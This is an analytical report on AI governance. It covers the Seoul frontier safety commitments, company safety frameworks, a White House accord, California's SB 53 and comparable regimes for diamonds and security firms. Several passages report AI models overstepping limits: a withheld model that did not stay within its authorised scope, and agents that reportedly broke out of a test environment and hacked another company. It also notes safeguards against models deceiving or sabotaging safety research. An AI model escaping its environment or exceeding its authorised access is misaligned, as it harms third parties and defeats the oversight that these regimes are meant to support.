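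Sceptics can point out that eight years of work began with one voluntary text and produced another. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre told Starks that the guidelines are not enough to hold the industry to account. She called for binding conditions in public contracts and enforceable law.

So far the texts have become more precise but not binding, and fewer governments have backed them as the demands on companies grew more specific. Eighty-one states support the Paris Call's general aims, while 14 governments endorsed the vendor guidelines at their launch. The comparison is imperfect because the Call has had years to collect supporters and far fewer governments attended the Pall Mall conference.

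A company that finds the Tech Accord or the Paris Call inconvenient has much less reason to spend money on escaping it than a company under legal sanctions does. In 2021 the US government placed trade restrictions on Candiru, an Israeli spyware company whose clients had used its technology against civil society. Panagiotopoulos found that Candiru then hired a Washington law firm and a lobbying firm to get the restrictions lifted.

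## What did AI companies promise at Seoul, and have they kept it?

Sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024, and four more have since joined. They promised to publish safety frameworks and, as a last resort, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. Twelve of the twenty have published a framework. There is much less evidence on whether they follow their frameworks, because the commitments created no monitor, complaints body or sanction.

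### What the companies signed

The original signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), xAI and Zhipu AI. Rishi Sunak, then the UK prime minister, said it was the first time so many leading AI companies from different parts of the world had agreed to the same commitments (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024).

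The frameworks were due by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. MLex (2025) reported that the chipmaker Nvidia, the American developer Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI signed the commitments three days before the summit. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese.

Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's best-known developers, have not signed the Seoul commitments. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), they and 15 other companies signed a separate Chinese text in December 2024. Its signatories pledged to assess models for safety before releasing them and to keep testing them afterwards.

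The Seoul text groups eight numbered commitments under three outcomes. Commitments I to V cover risk management, VI covers accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII cover openness to outsiders. The table below is based on AGORA's copy of the text.

| Commitment | What the company promises | Where the wording leaves room |
|---|---|---|
| I | To assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before deployment | Assessment before and during training, and use of outside evaluations, only "as appropriate" |
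| II | To set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to monitor how close its models come | Input from home governments "as appropriate" |
| III | To explain how it will find and apply measures that keep risks within the thresholds | The company chooses the measures |
| IV | To set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy the model | The company assesses the remaining risk |
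| V | To keep investing in its ability to carry out I to IV | Further mitigations "as needed" |
| VI | To adhere to I to V and assign people and resources to the task | The company decides what resources are "sufficient" |
| VII | To be open with the public about how it carries out I to VI | Exceptions for information that would increase risk, and for some commercial secrets |
| VIII | To explain how outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence | "If at all" |

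The signatories also affirmed eight existing best practices, including red-teaming, protecting unreleased models from theft, rewarding outsiders who find flaws, and reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do.

The publication deadline is the only date in the Seoul commitments. They do not task any later summit, including the 2026 one in New Delhi, with reviewing compliance, and they include no procedure for removing a signatory.

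### The promise to stop

Commitment IV is the most demanding part of the text, and the host governments highlighted it in their announcement. Suppose a company defines its threshold for intolerable risk as a model that could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. Tests before release suggest that its new model can do this, so the company adds filters that block dangerous requests and tests the model again. Under commitment IV, it may keep developing and deploying the model only if it assesses that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no available measure would achieve that, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

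This final promise has no qualifier such as "as appropriate", and it covers development as well as release, so a company that shelved the product but went on training the model would break it. However, the company in this example set the threshold, ran the tests and judged the filters itself. It could have avoided stopping by setting a higher threshold or rating its filters more generously.

The text does limit this freedom. A company should explain how it chose its thresholds, give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk, and take input from "trusted actors". The thresholds should also fit relevant international agreements that its home government has joined. But a company may define them by a model's capabilities, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which people use the model. An outsider with access to the model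 could test its capabilities, but an estimate of risk is harder to check because it depends on assumptions about who would misuse the model and how well the safeguards would hold.

The signatories also agreed that their approaches to the eight commitments "may evolve in the future", provided that they publish updates with their reasons. There was a good case for this in 2024, since methods for testing dangerous capabilities were new and a fixed rule might soon have required the wrong tests. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, welcomed the emphasis on refining approaches as the science developed. But the clause also lets a company rewrite a promise shortly before it becomes hard to keep.

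Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said in the UK government's announcement that regulation would obviously have to accompany it. California and the EU have since written safety frameworks into law.

### Which companies published a framework?

The fullest list is *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. METR counts twelve published frameworks and names six signatories that have published none. It lists the other two signatories, IBM and Samsung, separately. IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and METR says that this summary is not a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Including one or both of these documents would bring the count to thirteen or fourteen.

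Most of the smaller totals are older counts. An earlier copy of METR's list has eleven frameworks because Nvidia had not yet published its own. By March 2025 METR was counting twelve, so Nvidia, which signed three days before the deadline, was at most a few weeks late. The total was still twelve in the December edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

In that edition's comparison of the frameworks, nine included conditions for halting plans to deploy a model, and eight included conditions for halting its development. Commitment IV covers both, but only six companies' frameworks included both.

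| What the signatory had published by December 2025 | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with conditions for halting both development and deployment | Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 6 |
| Framework with conditions for halting deployment only | Amazon, Naver, xAI | 3 |
| Framework with conditions for halting development only | Magic, Nvidia | 2 |
| Framework with neither | Cohere | 1 |
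| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, TII, Zhipu AI | 6 |

None of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework, and neither has Mistral, although the deadline was a summit in its home country. The British government announced that the companies "will each publish" one, with no exception for those whose models had fallen behind the frontier. Those companies might see little reason to do so, since the commitments cover only frontier models.

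The Midas Project, a watchdog group, judged the companies more harshly nine days after the deadline. Its press release, published in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), said that ten of the sixteen original signatories had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six received an F.

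METR's list also includes ten of the original sixteen companies, but the matching totals are a coincidence because the two counts measure different things. METR lists companies that have published a framework, while the Midas Project assessed whether companies had done everything they promised. Meta and xAI are therefore on METR's list even though they failed the Midas assessment. xAI had published only a draft when the Midas report came out. The Midas grades reflect a campaigning group's view of quality, but later research agreed with its finding that even the better frameworks had vague thresholds.

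### What the frameworks commit companies to

The most detailed assessment of the frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management. They scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from high-risk industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four areas, each with equal weight:

- identifying risks;
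- analysing them and deciding how much risk is acceptable;
- reducing them;
- governing the process, for example through audits and clear responsibilities.

A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one where it met the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others checked the results for consistency.

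Anthropic scored highest at 34%, just ahead of OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so companies could make much stronger commitments without inventing anything new.

The gap was widest in governance, where a company that copied the best practices would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail something like a senior executive responsible for risk. These weaknesses are directly relevant to Commitment VI of the Seoul text, which asks companies to assign roles and resources. They are also among the easiest to correct, since banks and airlines have long experience of auditing and risk management.

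Thresholds are a more serious problem, because the promise to stop depends on them. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions for when a model has crossed a threshold. METR found capability thresholds of some kind in nine frameworks, but some frameworks commit the company more firmly than others. Meta says it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk, while xAI describes thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize".

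Some frameworks also make safety measures depend on cost or on what rivals do. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised certain security measures only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Google warned in its framework the same month that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul commitments include neither condition. Google's argument is reasonable, since one company's restraint may achieve little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model, but if every company waits for the others, none has to act. SaferAI's researchers similarly warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry.

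The scores measure companies against a deliberately ambitious benchmark, not their compliance with the Seoul text, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it kept about a third of its promises. The researchers acknowledged that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their method also rewards explicit wording, which put Meta one percentage point ahead of Google DeepMind. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for every score, so others can check whether the scoring was too generous.

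### Do companies follow their frameworks?

SaferAI scored only the documents. A company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it, or take precautions that it never describes, and SaferAI's researchers noted that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

They did report one apparent breach. xAI had promised in its framework to share the results of its evaluations, but in July 2025 it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report such results. The draft framework had also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks, and the final version, published in August, no longer contained them. The Seoul text requires companies to give public reasons when their approach changes, and removing a threshold that a model has just crossed calls for an explanation, although xAI could say that a draft did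 not bind it. Critics also accused Google of publishing too little about the safety of Gemini 2.5 Pro when it released the model.

Broader evidence comes from eight earlier voluntary commitments, which 15 companies made to the White House in 2023 and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, divided the commitments into 30 indicators and assessed all 16 companies. A company earned a point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every company independently, agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

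The average score was 53%, with OpenAI the highest at 83% and Apple the lowest at 13%. These results matter for Seoul because the eight best practices that the Seoul signatories affirmed cover the same subjects as the eight White House commitments, often in nearly the same words. The ten companies that signed both texts averaged 63%.

The average hides large differences between promises:

- All sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, which also helps to sell them.
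- Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.
- Eight companies scored zero on encouraging outsiders to report flaws.
- Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief would need in order to copy it.

The study gives two average scores for the protection of model weights, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.

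Companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safe AI development, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others. These averages don't show whether membership made the difference. The Forum publishes technical guidance on meeting such commitments, which may have helped, but its members were also the largest developers and had more staff to do the work and write about it.

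Like SaferAI, Wang and colleagues relied on public documents, so both studies may miss undisclosed work by companies. This matters most for security, where a company may have good reason not to describe its defences. Only one of the eight White House commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that scored zero for protecting model weights had therefore published no evidence of protecting them, but its weights may still have been secure.

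The scores could also be too high. Several companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound because they made no models that produced either. The researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct had the opposite effect. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The study also stops at the end of 2024, and does not show how much of the companies' conduct resulted from their promises. The Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting on progress, and the study proposes that signatories publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they have done to keep it.

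### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a new version. The previous version had committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The highest score in SaferAI's study went to the earlier version.

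The new condition is hard to reconcile with commitment IV. Under that commitment, companies are to continue only if they assess that the remaining risks would stay below their thresholds, with no exception for a company in a close race. A framework that allows development to continue in that situation leaves out something the commitment requires, even if the situation never arises.

Anthropic could defend itself in two ways under the text. The clause on evolving approaches covers all eight commitments, so read literally it also covers the promise to stop. Anthropic also published its new policy, as the clause requires of any change. A critic could answer that the clause lets companies find better ways to meet the three outcomes, but not abandon any of them. Otherwise, signatories would be bound only to announce their changes.

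The other defence is that a company may define its thresholds by an estimate of risk, so it could count only the danger that its model adds to what competitors' models already pose. If a rival were about to release an equally capable system, that added danger might be small, and the company could continue without crossing its own threshold. This is consistent with the wording, but it would make the promise weakest when several companies were close to building dangerous models.

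If a careful developer pauses while less careful ones continue, the pause may only hand them the lead, which is a serious argument for Anthropic's position. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in May 2024, when it and its competitors promised to stop without making any such exception. A joint commitment is partly meant to reassure each company that its rivals will stop too. The Seoul text could offer little reassurance, because six signatories published no framework and nobody was checking the rest.

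Anthropic's change also shows why a published framework is useful even when it is weak. Journalists could compare the old policy with the new one and report what Anthropic had removed. If Anthropic had kept its policy private, outsiders might not have known that it had made the pledge or withdrawn it.

### OpenAI withholds GPT-6.1 Astra

By contrast, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a release it had planned for October, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope that OpenAI had authorised.

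Commitment IV describes this kind of decision, in which a company tests a model, finds a risk it cannot yet control and does not deploy the model. The decision is also evidence that at least one company would give up a major release for safety reasons.

OpenAI's reported decision to withhold the model is weaker evidence that the Seoul commitments work. The decision concerned public release, while commitment IV also covers development. It would count as compliance only if it followed from a threshold in OpenAI's framework. The reported reason was that the model had exceeded its authorised scope, which does not establish that it had crossed a threshold. A prudent company might also have withheld the model without signing the commitments, because a model that ignores its limits could damage customers' systems and expose the company to lawsuits.

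OpenAI ran the tests and made the decision itself. If it had judged the same results acceptable, no outside body would have had the right under the Seoul text to see them or object. The company could also reverse its decision based on new tests that only its own staff had seen. Under Commitment VII, companies should share details they cannot publish with trusted actors such as their home governments, but only "as appropriate".

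### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. All six companies had also signed the Seoul commitments.

The accord is a single page. According to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to four layers of controls:

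- internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or gain unintended access to other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors.

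The accord commits companies to using an outside auditor, which the Seoul text leaves optional, and makes specific directors responsible for acting on the results. This addresses some of the governance weaknesses that SaferAI found. A competent auditor with access to internal records could also find out whether a company follows its framework, which researchers working from public documents cannot do.

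In other respects the accord requires less than the Seoul commitments. None of its four layers requires a company to set risk thresholds, hold back a model that crosses one, or publish what the auditors find. The auditors report to the company's board, so the public might learn of a failed audit only if the company disclosed it or someone leaked it. The accord also covers only six companies, all American, while the Seoul signatories include companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

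Much will depend on who audits the companies. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted. Two companies could therefore pass audits that examined quite different things. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which might narrow these differences. ICoCA, by comparison, accepts audits only from approved bodies working to recognised standards.

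The accord acknowledges that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". For now, the government has taken a lighter approach, which Trump called corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials to coordinate federal policy, consult companies and public interest groups, and report within 120 days (around the beginning of February 2027) on the risks and opportunities of AI. The four layers of the accord set no deadline for a company to appoint its auditor or its board committee.

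## When do national laws turn these promises into duties?

A national law can require a document from an international scheme before goods are traded, as diamond laws do with the Kimberley certificate. It can let companies operate only if they follow an international code, as Switzerland does with security firms. Or it can penalise a company for breaking its own published policy, as California's 2025 law on frontier AI does. An AI company in California therefore writes much of the standard a court would judge it by, whereas diamond dealers and Swiss security firms must follow rules that other people wrote.

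### The certificate as a condition of trade

The United States applies the Kimberley scheme through the *Clean Diamond Trade Act* (2003), which allows rough diamonds to enter or leave the country only if they have passed through the Kimberley controls. Customs officers check the certificate and don't have to work out whether a diamond paid for a war. A dealer who imports or exports rough diamonds without a certificate breaks US law.

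The U.S. Code sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for breaking the rules or trying to. Wilful violations carry a criminal fine of up to $50,000, and individuals can also go to prison for up to ten years. Company officers, directors and agents who wilfully take part face the same punishment. JCK reported that importers and exporters of rough diamonds must also file an annual report on their shipments and stocks, and that those who fail to do so risk the same civil and criminal penalties.

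For a dealer with a $1 million parcel of diamonds, losing the stones is a greater risk than a $10,000 fine. US customs law also allows seizure and forfeiture, according to PolicyRisk's *§3907 Enforcement* (2026).

Congress wrote in the Act's findings that "rebels and state actors" were using diamond money to finance military activities and atrocities. But the Act relies on the Kimberley certificate, so a diamond whose sale funded a government's army can still meet the Act's requirements. A national law that relies on an international document has the same gaps, and governments need other laws to close them, such as the sanctions on Russian diamonds.

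The EU regulation that applies the Kimberley scheme works in much the same way, but the member states' authorities administer it and each state sets its own penalties. A dealer could therefore face a heavier penalty in one member state than in another for the same offence.

### Why the diamond ban needs a waiver

Kimberley participants refuse diamonds from countries outside the scheme, which conflicts with a founding principle of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that members must offer the same conditions to all their trading partners. If India bought rough diamonds from Botswana but refused them from a WTO member outside the scheme, that member could complain of discrimination.

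Governments therefore asked the WTO for a waiver, which suspends the obligation for a particular purpose. JCK reported at the time that the waiver would cover countries in the Kimberley Process and any other WTO member that announced it wanted to be included. The EU still relies on it. The WTO's *European Union #229 (v.4)*, which records the EU's restrictions on the diamond trade, lists the waiver as their justification.

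The waiver is temporary. According to Global Affairs Canada's *Statements of Canada* (2024), a request to extend it was on the agenda of the WTO's General Council in December 2024. The Kimberley Process's heaviest sanction therefore depends partly on permission from the WTO, most of whose members have no large diamond industry. Governments that wanted to ban trade in another product with countries outside an agreement would face the same equal-treatment rule.

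### Switzerland's law on security companies

The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on Private Security Services provided Abroad* (2013) came into force in 2015. It applies to companies that provide security services abroad from Switzerland, or that recruit or train people in Switzerland for such work. It also applies to a company in Switzerland that merely controls a security firm elsewhere, so an owner cannot avoid the law by employing the guards through a foreign subsidiary. Ordinary guarding and event security in the EU and its close trading partners are exempt.

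Suppose a company in Zurich wants to protect oil executives in Libya. It must first declare the job to the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA), giving details of the client, the place, the staff and their training, and proof that it has signed the 2010 code of conduct for security firms. It must then wait up to 14 days for the ministry to tell it whether the job gives cause for a review. If not, the company can start work. If so, the ministry has a further 30 days to decide, and can extend that period.

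The company needs no general permit to operate, but the ministry must prohibit all or part of a job if the company does not comply with the code, if its staff lack the necessary training, or if it has committed serious human rights violations and not taken enough precautions against a repeat. Anyone who defies the prohibition can go to prison for up to a year. ICoCA can at most expel a member for breaching the code, but under this law a Swiss company can also lose a contract, and its managers can be prosecuted if they carry on with the prohibited work.

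The Act also bans companies from taking a direct part in hostilities abroad or supplying people who do. They may not provide services if it can be assumed that the client will use them to commit serious human rights violations. The maximum sentence for either offence is three years. The authorities can order a company to be dissolved if its activity violates a prohibition.

The Act also covers subcontractors, which ICoCA often cannot reach. A company that hires a subcontractor must make sure the subcontractor works within the same limits. If the subcontractor does not, the ministry must forbid the arrangement.

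The Act refers to the 9 November 2010 version of the code. If ICoCA revises the code, as it has considered doing, the new wording does not automatically become Swiss law. The government can adopt amendments that do not contradict the Act. This prevents a private association from rewriting Swiss law, but the legal standard may lag behind the one ICoCA applies.

### Ten years of Swiss declarations

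In 2025, 21 companies submitted 82 declarations, according to the FDFA's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The ministry opened one review, which it had not finished by the end of the year, and did not prohibit any activities. It also looked at 68 other activities and found that companies did not need to declare them.

Activity under the Act has fallen sharply. Swissinfo (2018) reported 450 declarations in 2017, a third more than in 2016. The number of reviews peaked at 26 in 2019, fell to three in 2020, and has been one a year since 2023.

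Rule changes explain some of this decline. Since 2021, companies have no longer had to declare some support for foreign armed forces, and in 2025 the ministry narrowed its definition of intelligence work. But neither change explains the fall in declared guarding jobs. In 2017, companies declared 279 jobs protecting people or property in dangerous places. In 2025, they declared eight jobs protecting people and none guarding property. They may have lost the business, moved it to another country or stopped declaring it, and how well the law has worked depends on which of these happened.

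The few criminal cases concern companies that may have bypassed the procedure. In one case, which began with a complaint by the ministry in 2023, prosecutors sanctioned one person for breaking the duty to declare and dropped part of the proceedings against two others. The ministry filed two more complaints in 2025 after its own inspections. Both involve possible failures to declare, and one also alleges direct participation in hostilities.

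These numbers are tiny, but the Swiss record, unlike ICoCA's, shows which rule each suspect may have broken and what prosecutors did about it. The ministry withholds the suspects' names.

The Swiss official Franz Perrez counts more than a dozen states that support the Montreux Document but have no specific law on private security companies. If the Zurich company moved to one of them, it might not have to report the job in Libya to anyone or sign the code. That state would still have its duties under international law, but its officials would be less likely to learn of an abuse before journalists did.

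### California and the company's own policy

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to AI developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

Each of these developers must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

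The framework must cover ten subjects, including risk thresholds, safety measures, outside assessment, protection against theft and the risks from models that the company uses only internally. But SB 53 requires the company to describe how it "approaches" each subject and seldom prescribes an answer. It does not specify where to set a threshold or require a company to stop if a model crosses one, which the Seoul signatories promised to do as a last resort. If a company's framework includes a promise to stop, however, SB 53 makes that promise enforceable.

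Several other duties produce evidence that officials and the public can use. A developer must:

- publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of outsiders' part in them, when it releases a new frontier model;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risks from internal use, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger;
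- refrain from false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework.

A company that fails to meet these duties or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it.

### One breach from framework to fine

Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before release, an outside laboratory will test every new frontier model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The laboratory is fully booked, so the company releases a model in March without the test. In the report it publishes with the model, the company says it followed its framework.

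An employee responsible for managing such risks who notices the omission can report it anonymously through a channel the company must provide. The company must update her every month on its investigation and share the disclosure with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. She can also go straight to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish her for it. This special protection covers only employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, although California's general whistleblower law also protects their colleagues.

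If the Attorney General sues, the company might argue that the model was an update and not a "new" model under its framework. If the court disagrees, it could impose up to $1 million for breaking the framework and up to another $1 million for the misleading statement. The company would avoid the second penalty if its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations when a company repeats the same mistake with several models.

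A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered by these duties. SB 53 does not let the Attorney General take a model off the market, so a company might decide to pay the fine if it expects to earn more than that from an early release. Bad publicity could cost the company more than the fine, especially if customers or investors learned that a court had found its safety statements misleading.

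The company could also have avoided the penalty lawfully by removing the outside test from its framework before releasing the model, then publishing the new version and the required justification within 30 days. SB 53 does not require officials to accept the justification.

### What counts as breaking a framework?

A dispute over the wording of a framework has already arisen. In February 2026 the Midas Project, which had graded the Seoul signatories, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, described the allegation as a possible first test of the law.

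OpenAI had rated the model "high" risk for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The company's framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from acting deceptively or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had apparently not put these safeguards in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. But OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it.

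The two sides also disagreed about the facts. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its staff. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading of the framework, it would still have to decide how far the company could resolve uncertainty about a model's abilities in its own favour.

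The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied.

Vague drafting gives a company some advantage in such a case, because the Attorney General has to show that the framework required the step the company left out. SB 53 requires courts to interpret the Act liberally to achieve its purposes. That might help the Attorney General, but the provision refers only to the Act, not to a company's policy.

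California could reduce the problem by expecting more precise frameworks. How detailed they should be is one of the choices the state faces as it implements the law, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy institute.

### How would the state find out?

The title of the Carnegie report refers to the theory behind SB 53, that the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check them, so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

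The text of the Act largely supports this criticism. Companies write the summaries and incident reports that state officials receive, and SB 53 provides for no routine audits or inspections. The Swiss foreign ministry, by contrast, can inspect a company's premises unannounced and seize material if the company refuses to cooperate. California may still get better at finding breaches. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

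In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

The definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. It covers:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury;
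- harm from a catastrophic risk;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in tests designed to provoke such behaviour.

An AI system can therefore break into another company's computers without triggering the duty to report, if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below $1 billion. Only the last item can apply before anyone suffers harm, and only if the system deceives its developer. A strict threshold spares officials from reading about every minor fault, but it also means developers may not have to report the near misses from which officials could learn most.

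OpenAI itself disclosed the hack and now wants California to toughen SB 53, the state's AI law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, blamed its narrower scope on Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, Wiener's earlier bill. Newsom had said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough".

Some of what the state learns will also stay hidden, because incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries that combine the information and leave out companies' names. Readers will see roughly how many incidents the state reviewed, but perhaps not which company had the most.

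### New York, Illinois and the EU

Other states have followed California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found signs of a consensus around laws that require companies to carry out and publish safety frameworks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers must register from November 2026, according to WXXI News' *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). In mid-2026, Illinois enacted a law based on New York's and California's (KPMG, 2026).

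If these state laws keep similar requirements, they could become a national standard in practice, because a company would have little reason to write a separate framework for each state. But KPMG also warned that the federal government might challenge or override some of them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted that critics argue the law's requirements could burden developers and hold back innovation.

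The EU's AI Act relies less on companies' own promises. It requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains in more detail how providers can do this, including by writing a safety framework. Signing the code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Companies that refuse have the same legal duties and must show in another way that they meet them.

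The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a provider to restrict or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. These powers are only a few months old, so companies' behaviour so far is weak evidence of how well they work.

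| Law | What a company must follow | Who wrote that standard | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Clean Diamond Trade Act | Kimberley certificate rules | Governments, with industry and NGOs | Fines up to $50,000, ten years' prison, loss of the stones |
| Swiss security services act | The Act and the 2010 code | Swiss parliament; companies, governments and NGOs for the code | Prohibition of a job, up to three years' prison, dissolution |
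| California's SB 53 | Reporting duties and the company's own framework | California; the company for the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties on systemic risk; the code is one way to meet them | EU lawmakers; independent experts for the code | 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of a model |

### Will companies write weaker policies?

If a company can be fined for breaking its own policy, its lawyers have a reason to make the policy easier to keep. They might replace "we will test" with "we may test", raise a threshold or remove a promise to stop. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that SB 53 sets a very low floor. He said a company basically has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary.

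Anthropic dropped its pause pledge in the month after SB 53 took effect, which seems to support this worry. But the reported reason was competition, which would have given the company the same motive without the law. xAI had also dropped its cyberattack thresholds before Newsom signed SB 53, when nobody could fine a company for breaking its own policy.

SB 53 also limits how far a company can weaken its framework. The framework must still address all ten subjects, and the company must publicly explain every material change. Covered developers that published nothing before must now publish a framework. The most likely result is that more companies will have frameworks, but the most ambitious companies will word theirs more cautiously. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025, the month before the law took effect, so repeating that comparison would be a good way to find out.

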